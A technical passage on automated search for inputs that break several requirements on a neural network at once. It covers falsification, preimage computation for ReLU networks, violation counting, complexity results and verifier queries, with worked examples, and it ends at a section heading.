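# Automated search for inputs that break several requirements on a model at once

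## What it means for one input to break several requirements

A trained model usually has to meet several requirements at once. A self-driving car should keep its distance from other vehicles, obey the speed limit and still reach its destination. A language model may have to be both truthful and polite. Engineers check such requirements by looking for inputs on which the model breaks them, and they have automated much of this search. Much of the work comes from two research communities. Researchers in neural network verification reason mathematically about networks whose weights are known. Researchers in falsification, also called search-based testing, run a system many times in simulation and use earlier results to guide each new test.

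Much of this work began with a single requirement. With several, the tester must decide whether an input has to break all of them or whether breaking any one is enough. A joint violation occurs when one input breaks every listed requirement. The literature describes both goals in nearly the same words, although a search for one can lead directly away from the other.

### Models, requirements and margins

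A neural network is a function f from vectors of real numbers to vectors of real numbers (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). The input domain X is the set of inputs that the tester allows, and a requirement is a condition on the output f(x). Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat correctly, but engineers can state partial requirements, for instance that a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

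A simulated vehicle's output is a record of its behaviour over time. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2020) uses a model of an automatic transmission whose inputs are throttle and brake. Over 30 time units, the engine speed must stay at or below a chosen bound, the vehicle's speed must stay at or below 60, and the gearbox must reach third gear at least once.

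A yes or no on each condition gives a search little to go on, so testers compute a margin, a number that is positive when the output meets the requirement and negative when the output breaks it. Conventions differ on a margin of exactly zero. For the speed condition, the margin is 60 minus the highest speed in the run, since the condition must hold at every moment. For the gear condition, it is the highest gear reached minus 3, since one moment is enough. Researchers in temporal logic call this number robustness. When it is far from zero, a small change in the behaviour cannot change whether the output meets the requirement. Margins come in different units, so when a search combines them, the margin for engine revolutions can outweigh the one for gears. This is known as the scale problem.

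### Three tasks that share a name

Take n requirements with margins m₁(x), …, mₙ(x). "Violating multiple requirements" can mean any of three things.

The weakest meaning is to break at least one requirement, that is, to find an x for which the smallest margin is negative. The testing literature calls this "falsifying a conjunction", because a conjunction is false if any of its parts is false. Peltomäki and Porres (2022), in *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*, accordingly search for the test that minimises the smallest margin. In one experiment they put three speed limits on the transmission model, below 35, 50 and 65 over the first 4, 8 and 20 time units, each binding only if the engine stayed under 3,000 revolutions per minute. Their algorithm broke at least one of the three limits in all 50 repetitions, after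 22.8 simulations on average. They argue that a search should concentrate on whichever requirement is easiest to break. This helps when one violation is enough, but a search for joint violations must also break the hardest requirement.

A tester may instead want a suite of tests in which each requirement fails somewhere. No single test has to break more than one.

An input x jointly violates a set of requirements when its largest margin is negative, because all the other margins are then negative too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) define a critical driving scenario this way, as one that violates every requirement on the list. They contrast this with earlier work that builds test suites to break as many independent requirements as possible. Sato and colleagues search for an input that satisfies several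 conditions at once, a task they call conjunctive synthesis. Negating each requirement changes the sign of its margin, so the smallest new margin is positive exactly when the largest old one is negative. A solver for conjunctive synthesis therefore also finds joint violations when it is given the negated requirements.

For a system that acts over time, "one input" means one whole run. If a car brakes too sharply early in a run and later misses its destination, that input breaks both requirements, even though the failures happen at different times. Wu and colleagues count violations this way, comparing values aggregated over an episode with fixed thresholds.

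A one-dimensional example shows how the three tasks differ. The model returns its input x unchanged, and x ranges from 0 to 10. Requirement A is that the output be at most 6, so inputs above 6 break it, and its margin is 6 − x. Requirement B is that the output be at least 8, so inputs below 8 break it, and its margin is x − 8. Every input breaks at least one requirement, because no number is both at most 6 and at least 8. The joint violation set, which contains the inputs that break both, lies between 6 and 8.

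| Input | Margin of A | Margin of B | Smallest margin | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −8 | −8 | 6 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | −4 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

A search that minimises the smallest margin ends at 0, which is as far as the domain allows from the inputs that break both requirements at once. A test suite containing only 0 and 10 breaks both requirements, but neither input breaks both by itself. Minimising the largest margin instead leads to 7.

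Realistic tests show the same gap. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) ran two driving agents through 227 simulated traffic scenarios, with 30 runs for each, and checked every run against a list of prioritised rules. Between 77 and 99 percent of runs broke at least one rule, depending on the agent and the type of scenario. In each of the four groups of scenarios, the agent trained by reinforcement learning broke every applicable rule at least once. But no single run by either agent broke all the rules, which would have given an error value of 1; the highest value was 0.999.

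That figure need not mean that a run came close to breaking every rule, because a rule's weight doubles with every rule ranked below it. In Chang and colleagues' four-rule example, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a run that breaks only the top two rules scores 12 of the 14 points, or 0.86. These runs also do not prove that a total failure is impossible, since 30 samples of a scenario leave most of its variations untried.

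### Witnesses, preimages and weakest preconditions

The simplest answer to any of these tasks is a witness, a single concrete input that shows the violation. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the standard formulation, which is to find an input x in the domain such that the system's behaviour on x violates the formula. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) notes that falsification algorithms have traditionally stopped at one such test, because one is enough to refute a requirement. In the example above, 7 is a witness for the joint violation of A and B. It proves that the two can fail together and gives a developer a case to replay. It does not show whether 7 is an isolated case or one point in a wide region of such inputs. A search that ends without a witness does not prove that none exists.

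The fullest answer is a preimage, the set of all inputs in the domain that f maps into a given set Y of outputs, or {x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y}. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small network that assigns each point of a square to one of four parking lots. The network gives each lot a score, and the preimage of "lot 1 scores at least as high as lots 2, 3 and 4" is the part of the square that the network labels as lot 1.

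Let Bᵢ be the set of outputs that break requirement i. The joint violation set is the preimage of the intersection of all the Bᵢ, which equals the intersection of their separate preimages. (The union of those preimages is the set of inputs that break at least one requirement.) A tester who knows the joint violation set can answer every narrower question about joint failure, but none of the following answers is enough to recover the set. If the set is empty, the requirements never fail together. If it is not, any member is a witness. The set's volume divided by the domain's volume is the share of inputs affected, which is 2 out of 10 in the example, and its boundary shows which conditions cause the failure.

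*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing the exact preimage of a neural network is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Even finding one solution to such a formula is hard in general.

The same idea appeared earlier in the theory of programming. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, defined the weakest precondition of a program S for a condition R as the necessary and sufficient condition on the starting state for S to finish in a state satisfying R. Earlier work by Tony Hoare had used conditions that were only sufficient. If the program subtracts y from x, and x should be positive afterwards, the weakest precondition is that x was greater than y. Requiring x to be greater than y + 5 would also guarantee the result,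 but it would exclude starting states that work. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, applied the weakest precondition to networks, where it is the same as the preimage, the set of all points in the domain that the network maps into the chosen output set. They observed that earlier methods, adapted to this purpose, could guarantee only a subset of those points.

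By Dijkstra's laws, the weakest precondition for "P and Q" is always that the weakest preconditions for P and for Q both hold, which is the intersection rule again. The matching law for "P or Q" is an equality only for deterministic programs. Suppose a program picks at random between an output that breaks only requirement A and one that breaks only B. Every run breaks A or B, but neither failure is certain. A tester who repeats the same input will soon see both failures, and may report a joint violation that has never occurred. When outputs are random, a joint violation requires both failures in the same output.

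### Approximating the set from inside and from outside

Exact preimages take so much computation that most methods compute an approximation guaranteed either to lie inside the true set (an inner approximation) or to contain it (an outer approximation). Every point in an inner approximation of a violation set is a real violation, though the approximation may miss some violations. An outer approximation may include inputs that are not violations, but every input outside it is free of that violation. The approximation is often a collection of non-overlapping polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) includes a version of the task in which the polytopes must lie inside the preimage and fill at least a required share of its volume.

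One way to approximate the joint violation set is to approximate each requirement's violation set separately and intersect the results. This preserves the guarantees, because the intersection of inner approximations lies inside the joint violation set and the intersection of outer approximations contains it. But the intersection may be very inaccurate even when each separate approximation is accurate.

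In the example, A breaks on the stretch from 6 to 10 and B on the stretch from 0 to 8. Suppose one tool returns 7 to 10 for A, which is 75 percent of the true set, and another returns everything from 0 up to but not including 7 for B, which is 87.5 percent. Both are reasonable inner approximations, but their intersection is empty, even though the joint violation set has length 2. In general, the intersection can miss as much volume as the separate approximations miss in total, here 1 + 1, so it can miss a small joint violation set entirely.

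Outer approximations have the opposite problem, since they can overlap where no joint violation exists. If B instead broke only below 5, A and B would never fail together. But an outer approximation for A from 5 to 10 and one for B from 0 to 6, each one unit too long, would still overlap between 5 and 6. An empty overlap proves that the requirements cannot fail together, but a non-empty one leaves the question open.

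Combining the requirements on the output side first, then approximating a single preimage, avoids both problems. When each violation is a linear inequality on the outputs, the violations together define a polyhedron, which is the kind of output set Zhang and colleagues designed their method for. The parking example already has this form, with three inequalities that must hold at once. The set is still not easy to find, but approximating it directly concentrates the tool's computation on the region where all the requirements are broken.

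### When joint violations matter, and when separate ones do

Faults that occur together can point to a cause that neither would reveal alone. In *Targeting Requirements Violations of Autonomous Driving Systems by Dynamic Evolutionary Search*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues describe two versions of a collision at a junction. In one, the car brakes hard but cannot stop in time. In the other, it speeds up past the limit to cut in ahead of the crossing vehicle, but still hits that vehicle. They argue that the second case is more useful for debugging because the speeding may explain the crash, which might not have happened if the car had slowed down and waited.

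Joint violations also show where a trade-off has failed. Chang and colleagues cite a Waymo car that swerved almost into oncoming traffic to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. Leaving the lane to spare a person is defensible, but a car that leaves its lane and still hits the rider has broken both rules without protecting anyone. Only a test that checks both rules in the same run can identify that case. Testers who care about worst cases also have reason to look for several failures at once. Luo and colleagues rank a combination of violations as more critical the more requirements it includes and the more important those requirements are.

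The number of combinations doubles with each added requirement. The seven requirements in Luo and colleagues' study give 2⁷ = 128 patterns of broken and kept requirements, though some cannot occur. A pattern is narrower than a joint violation because it also specifies which requirements hold. A joint violation of two named requirements leaves the other five open, so it covers 32 of the 128 patterns.

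Violations of a single requirement matter more when each requirement is a hard limit. If one collision is enough to rule out deploying a car, it makes no difference whether the car was also speeding. They also matter more when the requirements conflict. At one simulated junction, Chang and colleagues found a run in which the car failed to yield and crashed, and another in which it avoided the crash by swerving out of the drivable area. Both failures are worth fixing, but a search that accepted only runs breaking both the collision rule and the drivable-area rule could miss them.

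If a model almost never breaks one of the requirements, that alone can leave no joint violations. Wu and colleagues tested a driving controller on all ten pairs drawn from five requirements. It was hard to push the controller below the threshold for time to collision, and they could not compute an effect size for joint violations in the four pairs that included this requirement. The controller still broke other requirements in those pairs, such as the one on smooth acceleration, but a tester who counted only joint violations would have missed these failures.

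## Computing the full set of violating inputs exactly

When a search finds few joint violations, they may be rare, or the search may have missed them. A tester who knows a network's weights can sometimes find out which by computing the full set of joint violations. This works for networks whose only nonlinear step is ReLU, the function that returns its argument when positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function on each.

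### One linear function per activation pattern

A hidden neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies ReLU to the result. The neuron is active on an input if that result is positive, and inactive otherwise. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) defines an activation pattern as a list of ones and zeros that shows which neurons are active on some input.

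Once the pattern is fixed, ReLU drops out of the calculation. Active neurons pass their sums on unchanged, and inactive ones output zero. A network with one hidden layer then computes

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ hold the constants, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. This is a linear function of x plus a constant. Deeper networks repeat the same step.

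The inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. Each neuron contributes one of the linear inequalities that define it, since the neuron's sum must be positive if it is active and at most zero if it is not. Inside this polyhedron, a violation such as "y₁ is above 0.5" is one more linear inequality on x, so the violating inputs with that pattern also form a polyhedron. The whole violation set is the union of these polyhedra, with at most one for each pattern.

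When several requirements must be violated at once, each additional requirement of this kind adds an inequality to every polyhedron and never increases the number of polyhedra. Requirements that can fail in several ways take more computation. If a network must give one of five options the highest score, it fails when any of the other four scores higher, so the violating outputs form a union of four polyhedra. Two such requirements give up to 16 combinations to check within each pattern.

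According to the survey *When to Trust AI* (2023), the main restriction is that exact methods handle only piecewise-linear activation functions. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no linear pieces to list. Exact methods still cover many common designs, because convolution is linear and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, can be rewritten with ReLU.

### A worked example

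Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Its outputs are y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂. The requirements are y₁ ≤ 0.5 and y₂ ≤ 0.25.

The neuron h₁ switches on at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and h₂ at the line x₁ = x₂. These lines are the diagonals of the unit square, so they cut it into four triangles of equal area, one for each pattern. The table gives the outputs on each triangle and the share of the whole square on which each requirement fails.

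| Active neurons | y₁ | y₂ | y₁ above 0.5 | y₂ above 0.25 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only h₁ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 6.25% | 14.06% | 6.25% |
| Only h₂ | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| h₁ and h₂ | 2x₁ − 1 | 2x₂ − 1 | 18.75% | 7.03% | 6.25% |
| Whole square | | | 31.25% | 21.09% | 12.5% |

When neither neuron is active, both outputs are zero and every requirement holds. When only h₁ is active, the two outputs are equal, so every input that breaks the limit on y₁ also breaks the limit on y₂, which is lower. The inputs that break both limits satisfy x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 and form a triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75).

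With only h₂ active, y₂ = −y₁. The limit on y₁ fails where x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.5, but y₂ is negative there, so the two limits cannot fail together. With both neurons active, y₁ depends only on x₁ and y₂ only on x₂. Both limits fail where x₁ > 0.75 and x₂ > 0.625, which gives a four-sided region with corners (0.75, 0.625), (1, 0.625), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75).

The joint violation set therefore consists of two polygons that meet along the diagonal. Their union has a dent at (0.75, 0.75), so no single list of linear inequalities can describe it. The union covers 12.5 percent of the square. A tester who knew only the two separate failure rates, 31.25 percent and 21.09 percent, and assumed independence would multiply them and expect 6.6 percent, about half the true figure.

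### Working backwards through the layers

A tester can also work backward from the forbidden outputs to the inputs, rather than starting from the patterns and checking the requirements on each one, as in the table. Forets and Schilling (2023) describe this procedure in *The inverse problem for neural networks*. They credit the underlying result to much older work by Maire, which predates the common use of piecewise-linear activations.

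The procedure starts with a polyhedron of outputs, Cy ≤ d, where each row of C and d gives one inequality. If the last layer computes y = Wh + b, substituting for y gives CWh ≤ d − Cb, which is one polyhedron of h values with the same number of inequalities.

For a ReLU layer, let z be the vector of sums that enter it. For each combination of active and inactive neurons, the procedure sets the inactive neurons' outputs to zero, which turns the condition into CDz ≤ d. It then adds zᵢ ≥ 0 for each active neuron and zᵢ ≤ 0 for each inactive one. A layer of n neurons can turn one polyhedron into as many as 2ⁿ. The procedure discards the empty ones, carries the rest back through the linear layer before the ReLU, and continues until it reaches the inputs.

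In the example, the forbidden outputs satisfy y₁ ≥ 0.5 and y₂ ≥ 0.25. (Including the limits themselves adds only boundary lines, which have no area.) Going back through the output layer gives h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.5 and h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.25. Now let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and take the four combinations:

- If neither neuron is active, the conditions require 0 ≥ 0.5, which is false.
- If only h₂ is active, they require z₂ ≥ 0.5 and −z₂ ≥ 0.25, which contradict each other.
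- If only h₁ is active, they require z₁ ≥ 0.5 and z₁ ≥ 0.25, and the stricter one gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5.
- If both are active, they require z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0.5 and z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0.25, which become x₁ ≥ 0.75 and x₂ ≥ 0.625.

The two surviving cases are the two polygons found earlier. The last step is to intersect them with the unit square. This matters because an inactive neuron outputs zero no matter how negative its sum is, so preimages often extend to infinity.

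Forets and Schilling used the procedure on a network with one input and two hidden layers of three neurons, which they had trained to compute x²/20 for x between −20 and 20. They proved that it never outputs a negative number by showing that the preimage of the outputs at or below zero is empty. They also found that its outputs fall between 100 and 105 for inputs from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48, whereas x²/20 takes those values when x is between 44.72 and 45.83 on either side of zero. Testing inputs from the training range would not have found either interval.

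### How large a network exact methods have handled

Much of the evidence on size comes from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and takes five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn.

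Matoba and Fleuret, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), applied the backward method to a much smaller collision-avoidance network of their own, with three inputs and 16 hidden neurons. They fixed the angle between the aircraft and plotted the exact region of positions that leads to each piece of advice. The usual alternative divides the input space into small cells and checks each one. With 200 steps in each of the three dimensions, or 8 million cells, about 1 percent of the cells had corners with different advice. An analysis of a whole encounter must allow for every possible piece of advice in such a cell, and the resulting error can grow from one time step to the next.

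Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022) describe a related method in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. They solve a separate system of inequalities for every combination of active and inactive neurons, removing variables one at a time by pairing each lower bound on a variable with each upper bound. The number of inequalities can grow so fast that the worst-case running time is doubly exponential. They conclude that the full calculation is impractical for large networks and suggest computing only some of the pieces.

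Many of those combinations never occur. In experiments with wider layers, Forets and Schilling found that most of the sets produced by going backwards were empty. Going forwards from the allowed inputs and listing only the patterns that arise there can therefore take less computation. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) does this for lines and flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. It starts with the whole slice as one polygon. At each layer, if a polygon has corners on both sides of the line where some neuron switches on, SyReNN cuts the polygon along that line and checks both parts again. When no neuron changes state inside any polygon, it moves on to the next layer.

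The result is a list of polygons with a linear function for each. To find a violation set, Sotoudeh and Thakur intersect each polygon with the inequalities that describe the violation and take the union of the intersections. The list does not depend on the requirements, so a tester can compute it once and reuse it for every combination of requirements.

On eight slices of an ACAS Xu network, with the heading and both speeds fixed, SyReNN found between 30,769 and 38,965 linear pieces in 10.2 to 13.0 seconds, using 16 processor cores. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared it with DeepPoly, which computes upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs. Even when each slice was divided into 10,000 parts, DeepPoly gave only approximate boundaries and took at least eleven times as long. The exact plots also showed a fault in the network, which advised a weak left turn, towards the intruder, when the intruder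 was in a band behind and to the left of the aircraft.

Much of this speed comes from the restriction to two dimensions. Fifty lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 pieces, so the first hidden layer cannot produce more than that, although its 50 neurons have 2⁵⁰ combinations of states. With all five inputs free, the same layer can produce up to 2.4 million pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried extending their algorithm to more dimensions, but tracking every face of each piece took too much computation. Their tool uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can slightly misplace the pieces' corners, so a strict proof needs a second pass with exact fractions.

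Other researchers have run exact methods on ACAS Xu with all five inputs, within the bounded input regions that particular safety properties specify. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) visits the network's linear pieces one by one and checks whether the property fails in each by solving a set of linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints that fast algorithms can solve. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) computes the exact set of reachable outputs and intersects it with the set of unsafe outputs. Running time varies greatly from one network to another. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023), an exact analysis of one ACAS Xu property gave correct results where it finished, but exceeded its 48-hour limit on three networks.

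### Why the cost grows so quickly

A network with k layers of n neurons has 2ᵏⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, which Forets and Schilling give as the worst-case growth in the number of polyhedra. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Real counts can be far lower. In a small example that Stargalla and colleagues work through, with six hidden neurons, only seven of the 64 combinations occur. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite a theoretical result by Hanin and Rolnick that the expected number of pieces in randomly initialised networks grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Training can change this, and the result gives no guarantee for any particular network.

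The number of pieces an exact method must handle is also hard to determine in advance. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the pieces is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one piece is hard.

Listing the pieces might be unnecessary if the only question is whether the joint violation set is empty. That question is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of the problem's size in steps. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would make all of them solvable in polynomial time.

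*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) corrects an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues that the reachability problem for ReLU networks is in NP. The problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities leads to an output that satisfies another, which includes finding out whether an input can violate several linear requirements at once. The earlier proof used a violating input as the evidence for "yes", but did not show that such an input could always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern instead. Given the pattern, the network is linear, and a linear program can check in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists.

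The proof that the problem is hard translates logical formulas into networks. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 0 if a, b and c are all false and 1 if at least one of them is true. Adding up such expressions, one per clause, gives the number of clauses that hold, so deciding whether the sum can reach the total number of clauses is the same as deciding whether the formula has a solution.

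The problem is NP-complete even for a single requirement on a network with one hidden layer and one output. Adding more linear requirements does not move it into a harder complexity class. The difficulty comes from the ReLU neurons, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time if their number stays below a fixed limit.

### Counting the violating inputs

A yes-or-no answer does not distinguish a violation that affects one input in a million from one that affects a third of them, though the two call for different responses. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore ask how many inputs violate a property. They round inputs to a fixed number of decimal places so that the count is finite, then divide it by the number of allowed inputs to get the violation rate.

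They prove that this problem is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions exist instead of whether there is one. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since any count above zero means "yes". A problem is #P-complete if it is both in #P and #P-hard. Computing an exact preimage is #P-hard. Computing the exact volume of the set is #P-hard too, because this is true even for a single polytope given by its inequalities.

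The exact algorithm uses an existing verifier, a program that determines whether a region contains an input with a given property. The algorithm checks each region for violating inputs and, if it finds any, for safe ones. If the region has no violating inputs, it adds nothing to the count. If it has no safe ones, the algorithm counts the whole region. If it has both, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats the process on each half.

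The same algorithm can count joint violations, but "safe" then means that at least one requirement holds, so the verifier may need a separate check for each requirement. In the worked example, two rounds of halving discard three quarters of the square and leave the top right quarter, half of which consists of joint violations. Part of the boundary there is slanted, so rectangles can't fit it exactly, and the algorithm has to keep cutting along it until it reaches single grid points. A slanted boundary crosses roughly 100 cells of a 100-by-100 grid, but with five inputs and the same spacing it crosses on the order of 100 million cells.

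Marzari and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and on ACAS Xu, with a 24-hour time limit. The ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. A violation must therefore satisfy four inequalities at once, one for each of the other scores. The table shows some of their results, along with those of an approximate method they also propose.

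| Network | Exact rate | Time | Approximate range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 64 hidden neurons | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7–22.6% | 42 min |
| 2 inputs, 64 hidden neurons | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13–57.5% | 34 min |
| 5 inputs, 64 hidden neurons | not finished | 24 h | 8.42–13.2% | 122 min |
| 10 inputs, 64 hidden neurons | not finished | 24 h | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs, 300 hidden neurons | not finished | 24 h | 2.35–5.22% | 240 min |

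The approximate method, CountingProVe, samples some violating inputs and cuts the region so that about half of them fall on each side. It keeps one side at random and repeats this until the exact algorithm can quickly count the violating inputs that are left. After s cuts, each violating input remains with probability 2⁻ˢ, so multiplying the final count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average, even if the cuts were uneven.

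A single estimate could still be far too high. The method divides each one by 2^β, for a small positive β. This limits the chance that it is an overestimate to 2^(−β). The method then takes the lowest of t independent estimates, which is too high only if all t are. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the chance of this is at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives the upper end of the range.

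CountingProVe estimates how common violations are without locating them. When a network is too large for exact methods, a tester who needs the violating regions can approximate the preimage, as Zhang and colleagues do, or infer the regions statistically from samples.

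## Deciding whether any input breaks all the requirements

Checking whether any input breaks all the requirements takes far less computation than mapping or counting all such inputs. One example is enough to show that such an input exists, but ruling it out requires a proof that covers every allowed input. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Still, verifiers can often rule out huge numbers of activation patterns at once, which lets them produce proofs for networks far too large for exact enumeration.

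### Writing the question as a list of inequalities

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of the failure. When the requirements are linear, breaking all of them at once can be described as a list of inequalities that the network's outputs for a single input must all satisfy.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, in which the advice with the lowest score wins. Property 3 concerns two aircraft flying almost straight at each other. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. Its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. In this situation the network must not advise "clear of conflict".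 It does so only if that advice scores no higher than any of the four turns:

y(clear) ≤ y(weak left), y(clear) ≤ y(weak right), y(clear) ≤ y(strong left), y(clear) ≤ y(strong right).

An engineer would call this one property, but the query has the same form as a search for an input that breaks four requirements at once. Each requirement is that a particular turn must score lower than "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved that no such input exists for any of the 42 networks they tested, taking about 11 minutes per network on average. Property 2, the rule for distant, slower intruders, has the same form. Marzari and colleagues estimated its violation rate, and Katz and colleagues found an input that breaks it on each of 35 networks. These violations turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which may have been a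 turn.

Many verifiers read such queries in a standard text format called VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the meaning of a query precisely: given the networks, is there an input for which all the assertions are true? A tester therefore describes a joint violation by adding one assertion for each broken requirement. For the two-neuron example network and its requirements y₁ ≤ 0.5 and y₂ ≤ 0.25, the output part of the query is

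```
(assert (> Y[0] 0.5))
(assert (> Y[1] 0.25))
```

with positions numbered from zero. Putting both inequalities inside a single assertion, joined by "or", would ask for an input that breaks either requirement. The new version also lets one query refer to several networks, so a tester can look for an input on which both a network and its compressed copy fail. Version 1.0 allowed only one network, and users had to merge their models into a single file first.

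If each of m requirements can be broken in k ways, there are kᵐ ways to break them all together, each with its own list of inequalities to check. With k = 4, five requirements give 1,024 lists and ten give 1,048,576. Searching for an input that breaks at least one of the ten takes only 40 checks, each of a single inequality.

A tester can avoid writing out all the lists by adding neurons to the network that compute the largest violation score for each requirement. Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), three extra ReLU neurons can compute the largest of four scores, so ten requirements with four scores each need 30 extra neurons and only ten inequalities. The worst case is still exponential, because each new neuron can be active or inactive, but one bound may rule out many combinations at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen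 et al., 2026) describes a tool called Agate that similarly builds the whole specification into a single model.

### Trying to find a witness first

Many verifiers start with an attack because finding a witness ends the search. A common attack is projected gradient descent, which starts from a random input, computes how a small change to each input value would affect the margin, and takes a step that lowers the margin. If the step leaves the allowed domain, the method moves the result back inside. To find a joint violation, the attack lowers the largest margin.

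In the example network, the input (0.6, 0.5) gives y₁ = 0.2 and y₂ = 0, so the margins are 0.3 and 0.25. Both neurons are active there, so y₁ = 2x₁ − 1 and y₂ = 2x₂ − 1. The attack first reduces the larger margin by raising x₁. At x₁ = 0.8, the input breaks the first requirement and the second margin is now larger, so the attack raises x₂. At (0.8, 0.7), the outputs are 0.6 and 0.4, which break both requirements.

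An attack that starts at (0.2, 0.5) fails because neither neuron is active there. Both outputs are zero and small changes to the input don't affect them, which leaves the attack with no gradient to follow. The same is true throughout a quarter of the square, so attacks restart many times from different points.

### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

To prove that a requirement holds, a verifier needs a lower bound on the requirement's margin over the whole domain. This bound would be easy to compute if the network were linear. Linear relaxation lets the verifier treat the network like a linear one by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines.

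Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between l and u. If l is at least zero the neuron is always active, and if u is at most zero it is always inactive, so in both cases it is already linear. Otherwise,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) combines it with two lower limits, 0 and z, to enclose the graph in a triangle. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) uses the single lower line αz. This line is valid for every α from 0 to 1, so a program can adjust the slope to get a better bound.

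The upper line is least accurate at z = 0, where it overestimates the ReLU by −ul/(u − l). This error is 0.5 when z runs from −1 to 1, but only about 0.09 when z runs from −0.1 to 1. Tighter limits on each neuron therefore give tighter bounds on the output.

The verifier starts from the margin, written as a linear function of the last hidden layer, and works back to the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the true margin. If each input has its own range, this function reaches its minimum at a corner of the input region, and the signs of the coefficients determine which corner. According to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), this takes one backward pass through the network,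 much like the gradient calculation in training.

### Why the requirements must be bounded together

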